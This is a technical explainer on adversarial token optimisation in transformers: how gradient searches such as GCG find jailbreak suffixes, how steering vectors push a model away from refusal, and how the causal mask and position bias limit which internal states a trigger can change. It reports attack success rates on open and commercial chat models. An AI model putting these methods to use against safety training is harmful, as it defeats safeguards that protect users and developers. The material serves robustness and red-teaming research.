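# Adversarial token optimisation and the causal influence of input positions in transformers

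## Background: tokens, internal states and optimised inputs

Adversarial token optimisation is the search for input text that pushes a language model towards an output or internal state chosen in advance, called the target. The searcher may be an attacker who wants an answer that the model's developer trained it to refuse, or a tester who wants to know whether such an answer can be obtained. The searcher usually controls only part of the input. The text that the search places in that part to produce the target is called the trigger.

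A model processes a trigger in the same way as any other text, so the trigger's effect depends on how the model carries information from one position in the input to another. The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the neural network design behind GPT-like systems.

### From text to internal states

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or special markers. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "thanks for all the", which becomes the four numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number picks out one row of a learned table, the embedding matrix $W_E$. That row, a vector of $d$ numbers, is the token's embedding.

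The same step can also be written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, multiplied by $W_E$. The product is the same row as before, but the formula also makes sense for values between 0 and 1. This matters for optimisation because it lets us ask how the output would change if we mixed in a little of another token.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each position and that each layer adds to. Models encode word order either by adding a position vector to the embedding or as part of the attention step. $h_i^{(\ell)}$ denotes the residual-stream vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Such a vector is an internal state, also called an "activation" or "hidden state". For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) analyses a model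 with 32 layers and $d = 4096$. In that model, a prompt of 15 tokens produces 480 internal states, each a list of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer adds to the stream twice. In the notation used here, the updates that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* are:

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

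$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FFN}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The first line is the attention sublayer, which takes in vectors from several positions. The second is the feed-forward sublayer, which takes in the vector from a single position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. It uses the same weights at every position within a layer. Both sublayers first rescale their input vectors to a standard size. The formulas leave out this step, which also works position by position. Attention is therefore, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the only component that takes in information from other tokens' streams.

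### Attention and the causal mask

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies the incoming vectors by three learned matrices (the layer index is dropped from here on):

$$q_i = h_i W_Q,\qquad k_j = h_j W_K,\qquad v_j = h_j W_V$$

The query $q_i$ is the vector that the head uses to work out which positions matter for position $i$. The key $k_j$ is the vector at position $j$ with which the head compares that query. The value $v_j$ is the vector that position $j$ contributes to the result, in proportion to how well its key matched. For position $i$ the head computes

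$$\mathrm{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $\alpha_{i1},\dots,\alpha_{ii}$ are positive and sum to 1, so a head's output is always a weighted average of values. A further matrix $W_O$ brings the output back to length $d$, and the layer adds the contributions of all heads to the stream. The original transformer of 2017 had $d = 512$ and eight heads, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each.

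The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask: a position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. In practice the software computes the scores for all pairs of positions at once and then adds a matrix $M$ that rules out the forbidden pairs:

$$\mathrm{head}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V,\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & j\le i\\ -\infty & j>i\end{cases}$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions as rows, and the softmax is the exponential formula above, applied row by row. A score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the scaled scores at position 2 of a three-token input are 1, 0 and 5 for positions 1, 2 and 3. Without the mask, position 3 would get about 98% of the weight. The mask changes the weights to 0.73, 0.27 and 0, whatever token is at position 3. Training requires the mask because a model that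 could see the next token could copy it instead of learning to predict it.

### From internal states to an answer

After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the internal state at the last position, $n$, by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. The product $h_n^{(L)}W_U$ contains one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, either the most probable one ("greedy" decoding) or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_H$ after an input $x$ is therefore a product:

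$$P(y_1,\dots,y_H\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A search that targets an output string aims to increase this product. If the target is an internal state, the search compares vectors $h_i^{(\ell)}$ instead and does not have to generate an answer.

Chat assistants are causal language models, all of which, "whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for a widely used software library. A conversation must therefore be turned into a single sequence. A chat template does this by inserting fixed tokens that mark the speakers' turns.

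### Imposed tokens and free positions

Google's open Gemma models, for example, use a template to indicate roles and delimit turns, according to *Gemma formatting and system instructions*. For a single user message, the template puts a start-of-turn marker, the word "user" and a line break before the message. After the message, it adds an end-of-turn marker, a line break, another start-of-turn marker, the word "model" and a final line break, and then the answer begins.

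An input position whose token the optimiser may choose is a free position. Every other token is imposed: the optimiser must take it as it stands. Take the harmless request "Name a French river" and allow three free positions. If every word, marker and line break counts as one token, the input has 15 tokens, and the free block can stand in three places relative to the request:

| Placement | Positions 1–3 | Positions 4–10 | Positions 11–15 |
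|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | opening template tokens | □ □ □ Name a French river | closing template tokens |
| Infix | opening template tokens | Name a □ □ □ French river | closing template tokens |
| Suffix | opening template tokens | Name a French river □ □ □ | closing template tokens |

Five imposed tokens follow the suffix, and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last of them, position 15. The number of closing tokens varies between models. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes new markers for that generation, and the template of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, also inserts an empty reasoning block before the answer.

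Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, express the split between free and fixed positions as a set $\mathcal I$ of modifiable positions within the input. Their attacker is an ordinary user of a chat service, who can type into the user's turn but cannot change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the template. Zou, Wang and colleagues also keep the user's request fixed, because they want one suffix that works after many different requests. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, divide the sequence into fixed context, optimised tokens, fixed formatting tokens and target string, and note that the optimised block may stand anywhere, although most work puts it at the end. Which positions are free therefore depends on the searcher's situation and purpose. Someone who runs an open model on their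 own computer, for example, could optimise the template tokens too.

### Access, soft tokens and steering vectors

A searcher with white-box access has the model's weights, and so can read and change its internal states and compute gradients. With black-box access, the searcher can only send inputs and see what comes back. The loss measures how far the model is from the target, and the gradient lists how fast the loss changes when each number in the input changes a little. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) found that an attacker using gradients against a news classifier succeeded more often than one trying random character changes.

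White-box access also allows a search over a larger space. A discrete token's embedding must come from the table $W_E$, while a soft token can be any embedding vector. Soft tokens suit ordinary gradient descent because a vector can change in arbitrarily small steps, but users can't type them into a chat window. They are still a useful benchmark because every discrete trigger is also a permissible soft trigger. The best soft trigger of a given length is therefore at least as good as the best discrete one, though gradient descent may fail to find that soft trigger.

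A searcher who can edit internal states does not even need a trigger. A steering vector is a vector added to internal states during a run to change the model's behaviour:

$$h_i^{(\ell)}\leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)}+\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the behaviour. The method rests on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts as directions in the space of internal states. A common way to find such a direction is a difference of means. One collects $N$ pairs of texts, $x_p^{+}$ with the behaviour and $x_p^{-}$ without it, runs all of them through the model, reads the internal state at the same layer and a corresponding position in each, and averages the differences:

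$$v=\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N}\Big(h^{(\ell)}(x_p^{+})-h^{(\ell)}(x_p^{-})\Big)$$

If the average state is $(3,1)$ for German texts and $(1,1)$ for English ones, then the difference is $v=(2,0)$. Subtracting cancels what the two groups share but keeps every average difference between them, including unwanted ones, so closely matched pairs are preferable.

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) built a mean-difference steering vector for each of four layers from German prompts and responses paired with their English counterparts. With these vectors added at the template tokens between the user's text and the answer, using $\alpha=2$, the small model Gemma-2-2B answered 27 of 30 English prompts in German. Of two studies that Akar cites, one found mean differences better than other constructions, while the other found the method less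 effective than earlier work had suggested. Steering requires access to the model's internals during generation, whereas a trigger is plain text once found and needs white-box access, if at all, only during the search.

### Why people optimise inputs, and how the search developed

Token optimisation is best known as a way to attack models, but early work also had other aims. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to make classifiers more robust as well. When they trained their news classifier on adversarial texts produced by their method, the attacker's success rate fell from 98% to 69%. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) treats the same method as a form of explanation, because it identifies the token whose replacement would change the model's loss most. Token optimisation can also be used to design prompts. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for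 tokens that would turn a sentiment task into a fill-in-the-blank question for RoBERTa, a language model that had not been trained on that task. The optimised prompt reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for their handwritten prompt.

HotFlip used a single gradient computation to estimate how every possible character swap in a text would affect a classifier, instead of running the classifier once per swap. With some restrictions, it worked for whole words too. AutoPrompt applied the idea to language models and searched for one set of trigger tokens to share across all inputs of a task. In 2023 Zou and colleagues turned the technique against the safety training of chat models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search that swaps one token at a time. The main change from AutoPrompt is that GCG considers swaps at all free positions in each step, while AutoPrompt settles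 on one position beforehand. In tests on making Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce an exact target string, GCG succeeded in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial systems to which the researchers had only black-box access, in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though in only 2.1% on Claude. Those systems are long out of date, but the approach still works. In a revised version of *Faster-GCG*, Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 78.1% on five open models released between July 2023 and February 2026.

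All such figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The choice of judge can affect the rate as much as the attack does. On Vicuna, GCG produced the exact target string for 88 of 100 strings, but in a companion test that counted any harmful compliance, it succeeded on 99 of 100 behaviours. Akar steered Gemma-2-2B away from refusal on 22 harmful requests and scored the same responses in two ways. A check for stock refusal phrases counted 18 successes, while the HarmBench classifier, a language model that judges whether a response is harmful, counted 11. A response can evidently avoid the stock phrases without providing what was requested. Akar also applied his own judge to the published outputs of Steering-SSR, an earlier method that optimises text towards internal states, and found substantially lower success rates than its paper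 had reported.

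## Which internal states a token position can influence

Within a single layer, the causal mask stops a position from attending to anything after it. Induction over the layers shows that information from a later token cannot reach an earlier position through several layers either. A free position can therefore change only the internal states at its own position and later ones, and this is known before any search begins.

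### The causal order

The claim is that the state at position $j$, after any layer, depends only on the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_j$:

$$h_j^{(\ell)}=F_j^{(\ell)}(x_1,\dots,x_j)\qquad\text{for }\ell=0,1,\dots,L$$

At layer 0, the state at position $j$ is the embedding of $x_j$, plus a vector for position $j$ in some models, so it depends on no other token. Suppose that after layer $\ell-1$ the state at each position depends only on tokens up to that position. The attention sublayer at position $j$ takes in only $h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_j^{(\ell-1)}$, so its output depends only on tokens up to $j$. The feed-forward sublayer and the rescaling steps work on the vector at position $j$ alone, so they add no dependence on other tokens. The claim therefore holds after layer $\ell$ and, by induction, after every layer.

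*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) uses the same one-layer step to analyse how information travels through decoder-only transformers. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) describes the whole model as a recurrence, in which the states at a position are a function of its own token and the states at earlier positions.

The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so training cannot change the result, but a different mask can. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also analyse a prefix mask, under which the tokens of an opening block attend to one another in both directions, so a later token in the block can change the states of an earlier one.

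For the request "Name a French river" with three free positions, which made an input of 15 tokens, the causal order has these consequences:

- A prefix at positions 4–6 can change the states at positions 4–15, including all those on the request.
- An infix at positions 6–8 can change positions 6–15. The states on "Name a" stay as they are.
- A suffix at positions 8–10 can change positions 8–15 and everything the model generates afterwards, since each new token of the answer stands further to the right. It cannot change any state on the request.

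A suffix therefore cannot change how the model encodes the request. It can only change what later positions take from that encoding. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that optimised suffixes do this to an unusual degree.

If the target is a state at position $j$, then every free position after $j$ is useless for it. The derivative of $h_j^{(\ell)}$ with respect to any later embedding is exactly zero, so a gradient-guided search gets no signal from those positions, and trying tokens there at random would not help either. (Programmers can use this as a test: a non-zero gradient at a later position means that the code has a bug.)

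### Eighteen states

For example, a model with 3 layers has 18 internal states on an input with 6 positions, not counting the embeddings. The table shows how a block of two free positions can affect the states at each position. "Own" means the position's own token is free, and "attention" means free tokens at earlier positions can affect its states.

| Free positions | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 | Pos. 6 | States affected |
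|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | own | own, attention | attention | attention | attention | attention | 18 |
| 3–4 | none | none | own | own, attention | attention | attention | 12 |
| 5–6 | none | none | none | none | own | own, attention | 6 |

If $f$ is the earliest free position, the free tokens can affect $(n-f+1)\,L$ of the $nL$ states. For example, freeing position 5 as well as position 2 leaves the count at 15, but gives the search more ways to set the states from position 5 onwards.

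These numbers apply when each position can attend to all earlier ones in every layer. Under a sliding-window mask, which Wu and colleagues also consider, a position attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. With a window of two tokens (the position itself and its left neighbour), influence moves forward by at most one position per layer. Position 1 could then affect two states in layer 1, three in layer 2 and four in layer 3, a total of 9 instead of 18.

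### Targets at free and at imposed positions

Free tokens at positions 5–6 can affect six states, all at those two positions, while free tokens at positions 1–2 can affect 18 states, 12 of them at imposed positions. States at free positions and states at imposed positions have to be influenced in different ways.

At a free position, the searcher chooses the token, which directly sets the starting vector $h_j^{(0)}$. The searcher can therefore influence even a target after layer 1 at the first position, but only by choosing a different token from the vocabulary.

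The starting vector at an imposed position is fixed, so free tokens can influence the states there only through attention. The layer 1 query is also fixed, because the model computes it from the starting vector. In that layer, an earlier free token contributes only its key and value, and any attention weight it gains reduces the weight on other tokens. From layer 2 onwards, free tokens can also affect the query at the imposed position, and the keys and values at other imposed positions between the free token and that position. Targets for steering an answer are usually states at imposed positions, such as those at the template tokens in Akar's experiment with German answers.

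### Counting paths

So far the question has been whether influence is possible. How strong it is depends on the routes that information can take and on how much each route passes on. A path from position $i$ to position $j$ is a list of positions, one after each layer, that starts at $i$, ends at $j$ and never moves left:

$$i=k_0\le k_1\le\dots\le k_L=j$$

In every layer the path either stays where it is or jumps forward by attention. The total distance $j-i$ has to be divided among $L$ layers, and the number of ways to do this is

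$$\binom{j-i+L-1}{L-1}$$

With three layers, position 5 has 3 paths to position 6, because the one step forward can happen in layer 1, 2 or 3. Position 1 has $\binom{7}{2}=21$ paths to position 6, and position 6 has a single path to itself. In a model of realistic size, with 32 layers and a 15-token prompt, the first position has about 167 billion paths to the last one, the second-to-last has 32, and the last has one.

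If every path carried the same influence, early tokens would overwhelm late ones. A path's contribution, however, is a product of weights. Barbero and colleagues bound the sensitivity of the last position's final state to a small change in the embedding at position $i$ by a sum over paths:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C\sum_{i=k_0\le\dots\le k_L=n}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}$$

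Here $y_n$ is the last state after a final rescaling, $C$ is a constant, and $\bar\alpha_{ab}$ is the attention weight from position $a$ to position $b$ divided by a normalisation constant, plus 1 if $a=b$. The extra 1 stands for the residual stream, which passes a position's vector on unchanged. A thousand paths with tiny weights can therefore add up to less than one path along the residual stream. The formula is only an upper bound, so a large value does not guarantee a large effect. Barbero and colleagues derive it by treating the attention weights as independent of the input, so it leaves out changes to those weights, which are one of the main effects a trigger can have.

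The six-position example shows how weights and path counts come apart. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, models an untrained transformer by letting each position spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions, so that position $i$ gives each of them a weight of $1/i$. If $M$ is the matrix of these weights and $\alpha$ is the share of attention in each layer's output, then one layer corresponds to the matrix $(1-\alpha)I+\alpha M$, and the last row of its $L$-th power contains the influence of each position on the last one. For 6 positions and 3 layers this gives:

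| | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 | Pos. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths to position 6 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Influence, attention only ($\alpha=1$) | 62.4% | 21.6% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Influence, half residual ($\alpha=\tfrac12$) | 29.4% | 18.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 8.8% | 19.8% |

Without a residual stream, positions with more paths have more influence. When there is a residual stream, position 6 has more than twice the influence of position 5, despite having a third as many paths.

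Uneven attention can change the order. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) gives a three-token example in which the second token puts 99% of its attention on itself and the third puts 98% of its attention on the second. After a moderate amount of mixing, the second token accounts for 84% of the influence on the last state and the first token for 2%, even though the first has the most paths.

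Distance can matter in its own right too. ALiBi, a position encoding, subtracts $m(j-i)$ from the attention score between positions $j$ and $i$, where $m$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every path from $i$ to $j$ covers the same total distance and so picks up the same total penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a network of attention layers without a residual stream, the influence is then, up to constant factors,

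$$\binom{j-i+L-1}{L-1}\,e^{-m(j-i)}$$

The first factor grows with distance and the second shrinks. In the paper's approximation, their product peaks at a distance of $(L-1)/(e^m-1)$. For 32 layers, that is about 48 positions back if $m=0.5$ and 18 if $m=1$. Adding layers moves the peak further back, and a stronger penalty (larger $m$) moves it closer.

### Position bias in trained models

Position bias is a model's tendency to depend more on some input positions than on others, regardless of the text there. In the best-known example, called "lost in the middle", models often retrieve facts less reliably from the middle of a long text than from its beginning or end.

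Wu and colleagues prove that in attention-only networks with bounded weights, all influence converges on the first token as the number of layers grows. They also trained small networks to look up an item's label among eight item-label pairs, with the right answer equally likely to be in any position. To measure position bias, they put the same item in two places and compared accuracy when the right label was at the earlier place with accuracy when it was at the later one. Deeper networks favoured the earlier place more strongly with every position encoding they tried. Accuracy dipped in the middle only when the answers in the training data were at the beginning and the end, so part of the bias can come from the data.

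In ten large pretrained models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, Herasimchyk and colleagues found that influence was spread broadly across the input rather than collapsing completely onto the first token. They measured influence by taking the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each embedding and averaging over many texts. The profiles were often U-shaped, high at both ends and lower in between. A theory without the residual stream had an average error of 0.62, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means that all influence is at the wrong end. The error fell to 0.09 when the theory included the balance between residual stream and attention, measured separately for each layer. Blanking out one token at a time gave similar profiles, which makes it less likely that the shape is an artefact of using gradients. The group then scaled the output of every attention sublayer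 up or down by 20% in six models. The theory correctly predicted the direction of change at both ends of the text in all 24 comparisons, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

Researchers disagree about how far the architecture alone explains the U-shape. Chowdhury found it in a randomly initialised 24-layer Qwen2 model and concludes that causal masking and residual connections force it. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, conclude that neither mechanism alone forces such a shape, and the three-token case above shows that the two combined can also produce a peak in the middle. Chowdhury's result is convincing for untrained models, whose attention is close to even, but training changes the attention weights. In the pretrained version of the same Qwen2 model, the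 broad U-shape remained, but sharp spikes appeared on top of it. When Chowdhury joined unrelated 300-token excerpts into one text, the spikes were at the joins.

These profiles are at most a starting point for optimising a trigger. They are averages over ordinary text, whereas trigger optimisation is a search for rare token sequences with unusual influence. A large gradient at a position also does not mean that the model will retrieve the content at that position, as Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. both note about their own measurements.

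### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights can be a poor guide to a token's influence. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion.

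Despite this attention, the marker contributes little, because its value vector is unusually short. A head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream and is in effect switched off. A single well-chosen token can switch a head on. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, which has a long value vector, and otherwise attends to the marker.

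The sink also limits the influence of all other tokens. Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change spread much further through the model's internal states when they had first removed the marker. They argue that models learn sinks because this limit keeps deep stacks of attention layers from blending all tokens together.

In a chat prompt, the marker is usually one of the imposed tokens, so a user's prefix starts a few positions later and does not take over the first position's role. Even if a searcher can remove the marker, doing so can break the model. In small models trained with a marker always in first place, leaving it out made the sink disappear and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker formed a sink at whatever token came first.

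### Many tokens, one last state

The model predicts the next token from a single vector of $d$ numbers, the final state at the last position, however long the input is. The resulting loss of information is called over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026), which treats transformers as graph neural networks, describes over-squashing as the compression of an exponentially growing set of inputs into fixed-size vectors.

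In the 2024 paper, Barbero and colleagues prove a related result called representational collapse. It concerns a sequence and a copy of it with the last token repeated once more. If the position encoding's effect fades with distance, their final states become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. Computers store these states with limited precision, so at some length the model can no longer distinguish the two inputs. In Gemma 7B, the difference approached the limit of precision after about 50 repeated digits. Varied digits delayed the effect, and a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

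Tests on Gemini 1.5, a commercial model, gave similar results. When asked for the last element of a row of ones that ended in a zero, the model began to answer "one" at about 300 elements. It did better when the zero came first and the question was about the first element. Barbero and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of paths, but a hint to check carefully also improved the answers considerably. Information about the zero therefore cannot have been lost entirely, and the attention weights probably explain part of the failure.

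The theorem covers a special kind of input, and an optimised trigger rarely consists of one token repeated hundreds of times. It still shows that causal order sets only an upper bound on which states a token can influence. A free token may precede the target position, and be connected to it by billions of paths, yet leave the target state unchanged at the numerical precision in which it is stored.

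### When inserted tokens shift the others

The proof compares inputs of equal length that differ in some tokens. Inserting a trigger into a prompt also shifts every later token to a higher position, and the effect of this shift depends on how the model encodes positions.

With absolute position encodings, as in GPT-2, the model adds a vector $p_j$ to the embedding at position $j$. In the river example, "Name" is at position 4. A three-token prefix moves it to position 7, so its starting vector changes from $e_{\text{Name}}+p_4$ to $e_{\text{Name}}+p_7$. The states at the request's tokens would therefore change even if no head attended to the prefix.

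Rotary encodings (RoPE), which many current models use, rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to the position number. The rotations combine in such a way that the score between positions $i$ and $j$ depends only on their distance:

$$\text{score}_{ij}\propto q_i\,R_{i-j}\,k_j^{\top}$$

$R_{i-j}$ is the rotation matrix for a distance of $i-j$. Moving both tokens by three places does not change the score, provided that $q_i$ and $k_j$ are unchanged. The same is true of ALiBi, whose penalty also depends only on distance. But an insertion does change the distance between tokens on opposite sides of it. With an infix in "Name a □ □ □ French river", the distance from "a" to "French" grows from 1 to 4. A three-token suffix leaves all distances within the request unchanged but moves the closing template tokens three places further from it.

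A model with rotary encodings can still be sensitive to absolute position. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) identifies channels of the internal states (single entries of the vector) whose values rise or fall steadily with the token's position, and traces part of the position bias to them. Shifting a token may therefore change its value in such a channel, even when the encoding itself depends only on the distances between tokens.

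Comparing a prompt with and without a trigger therefore mixes the effect of the chosen tokens with that of the shift. Any extra tokens also take a share of the attention. Comparing the trigger with neutral filler of the same length in the same place removes the shift and isolates the effect of the token choice.

### Targets that span several positions

A target may consist of states at several positions. Suppose that a search tries to bring the states at a set of positions $T$ close to chosen vectors $t_j$ and adds up the squared distances:

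$$\mathcal L=\sum_{j\in T}\big\|h_j^{(\ell)}-t_j\big\|^2$$

Because of the causal order, every term with $j$ before the earliest free position is constant, and the loss can never fall below the sum of these constants. If $T$ covers the four words of "Name a French river", a prefix can affect all four terms, the infix only those for "French" and "river", and a suffix none. A search with the infix may seem to stall at a high loss when the loss is already as low as the infix can make it, so it makes sense to report the terms separately or to drop the constant ones from the start.

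Averaging the states over $T$ before comparing them with a single vector makes the problem harder to see but does not remove it. With the infix, two of the four states in the average are fixed, so the states on "French" and "river" would have to overshoot to compensate. The choice of layer also matters. After layer 1, a free token has only one path to each later position, directly through that layer's attention, while a target in a deeper layer also allows paths through the positions in between.

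## What it means for a target to be reachable

A target is reachable if some choice of tokens at the free positions produces it, exactly or within a stated tolerance. Causal order determines which internal states a free token can change, but not whether any token in the vocabulary changes them in the desired way. Reachability depends on the kind of target and on what counts as producing it.

### Kinds of target

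The table lists targets roughly in order of how much they demand. The last column is for a model with $d=4096$.

| Target | What the trigger has to achieve | Numbers that have to match |
|---|---|---|
| One next token | That token has the highest logit at the last position | none |
| An output string | Each token of the string has the highest logit when its turn comes | none |
| A projection on a direction | The state's component along a chosen vector has a chosen value | 1 |
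| A full state at one position | All entries of the state have chosen values | 4,096 |
| States at several positions and layers | All entries of all these states have chosen values | 4,096 per state |

An output target does not determine the internal states, because many different states give the same token the highest logit. A target for the projection $h\cdot v/\|v\|$ constrains the state along the vector $v$ and leaves the other 4,095 dimensions free. These targets are only roughly ordered by difficulty, since pushing a projection slightly past a threshold may be much easier than eliciting a string of 50 tokens.

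At the strict end, the target is all 480 states of a 15-token prompt in a 32-layer model, which contain almost two million numbers. These numbers are not independent, because the model computes each layer from the one before. If two inputs of equal length have the same states at every position after one layer, they also have the same states in all later layers, and greedy decoding picks the same next token for both. The rest of the answer may still differ, because the generated tokens also attend to the input's states in the layers before the match. The next token will be the same as long as the final states at the last position match.

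### Exact, approximate and behavioural reachability

Let $u$ be a trigger of $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal V$, and let $x(u)$ be the whole input containing the trigger. The target is either a behaviour or a vector $t$ at position $j$ after layer $\ell$.

- The vector is exactly reachable if $h_j^{(\ell)}(x(u))=t$ for some $u\in\mathcal V^k$.
- It is approximately reachable within a tolerance $\delta$ if $\|h_j^{(\ell)}(x(u))-t\|\le\delta$ for some $u$.
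- A behaviour is reachable if, for some $u$, the model's answer to $x(u)$ passes a stated test. The test may ask for an exact string or for a judge's verdict, such as "the answer is in German".

Suppose that an English prompt has the state $(1,1)$ and that a steering vector $(2,0)$ for German moves it to $(3,1)$. A searcher wants to achieve the same with text and has only three triggers to choose from:

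| Trigger | State | Distance from $(3,1)$ | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(2.9,\ 1.2)$ | 0.22 | German |
| B | $(3.4,\ -2.0)$ | 3.03 | English |
| C | $(0.5,\ 4.0)$ | 3.91 | German |

No trigger reaches the target state exactly, but trigger A reaches it within a tolerance of 0.5. If the target only requires a projection of at least 3 onto the direction $(1,0)$, trigger B reaches it, although the answer stays in English. Triggers A and C both produce the behaviour, but C does so from a state far from the target.

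For the next token, one can calculate how close a near match has to be. Let $t$ be a final state at the last position (after the last rescaling), $y$ the token with the highest logit there, and $w_y$ the column of $W_U$ that produces this logit. If the state moves by at most $\delta$, the lead of $y$ over another token $z$ changes by at most $\delta\|w_y-w_z\|$. The model therefore still picks $y$ if

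$$(w_y-w_z)\cdot t>\delta\,\|w_y-w_z\|\qquad\text{for every }z\ne y$$

If $y$ leads every other token by at least 3 and none of the norms exceeds 1.5, any state less than 2 from the target gives the same token. No such simple rule exists for targets in earlier layers, because later layers can enlarge a small difference.

### Reachable outputs

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, define reachability for outputs in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can steer a system. They write $x_0$ for the imposed tokens and put the trigger $u$ in front of them. The reachable output set contains every string that some trigger of at most $k$ tokens can elicit:

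$$\mathcal R_y^k(x_0)=\{\,y:\ \text{the model continues } u+x_0 \text{ with } y \text{ for some } u \text{ with } |u|\le k\,\}$$

The definition assumes greedy decoding, so every input has a single answer. It excludes the trivial case in which the searcher writes $y$ directly into the answer, but allows a trigger that contains $y$ and an instruction to repeat it.

A model is fully output controllable if the reachable set, with no limit on $k$, contains every possible string for every $x_0$. No experiment can check this, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version. A model is $k$-$\varepsilon$ controllable on a dataset $\mathcal D$ of pairs $(x_0,y)$ if

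$$\Pr_{(x_0,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,y\notin\mathcal R_y^k(x_0)\,\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of targets that are unreachable, whereas the tolerance $\delta$ above is a distance. If a search finds a trigger of at most 10 tokens for 940 of 1,000 pairs, the model is 10-0.06 controllable on those pairs. The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the dataset and should be lower for likely continuations than for rare ones. Finding a trigger proves that a target is reachable, but a search can miss triggers that exist, so the true share of unreachable targets may be smaller than the measured one. Searches therefore give only a lower bound on the reachable set. Bhargava and colleagues derive an upper bound, but only for a single attention layer.

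In principle, a vocabulary can also contain tokens that cannot rank first whatever the internal state $h$. The logit of token $y$ is $h\cdot w_y$. If $w_y$ is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, then its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and cannot exceed the highest of them. For example, with $d=2$, suppose three tokens have the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. A fourth token with the vector $(0,\,0.1)$ cannot have a higher logit than all three, because its vector is their average with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

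This can happen because the output layer has a low rank, computing the logits of tens of thousands of tokens from a few hundred or thousand numbers. In 2022, Grivas and colleagues looked for such tokens in published models and found that they are rare. This is geometrically plausible. Token $y$ has the highest logit at the state $h=w_y$ if the squared length of its vector $w_y$ exceeds that vector's dot product with every other token's vector. In a space with many dimensions, vectors that point in unrelated directions have comparatively small dot products.

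### A state identifies its input

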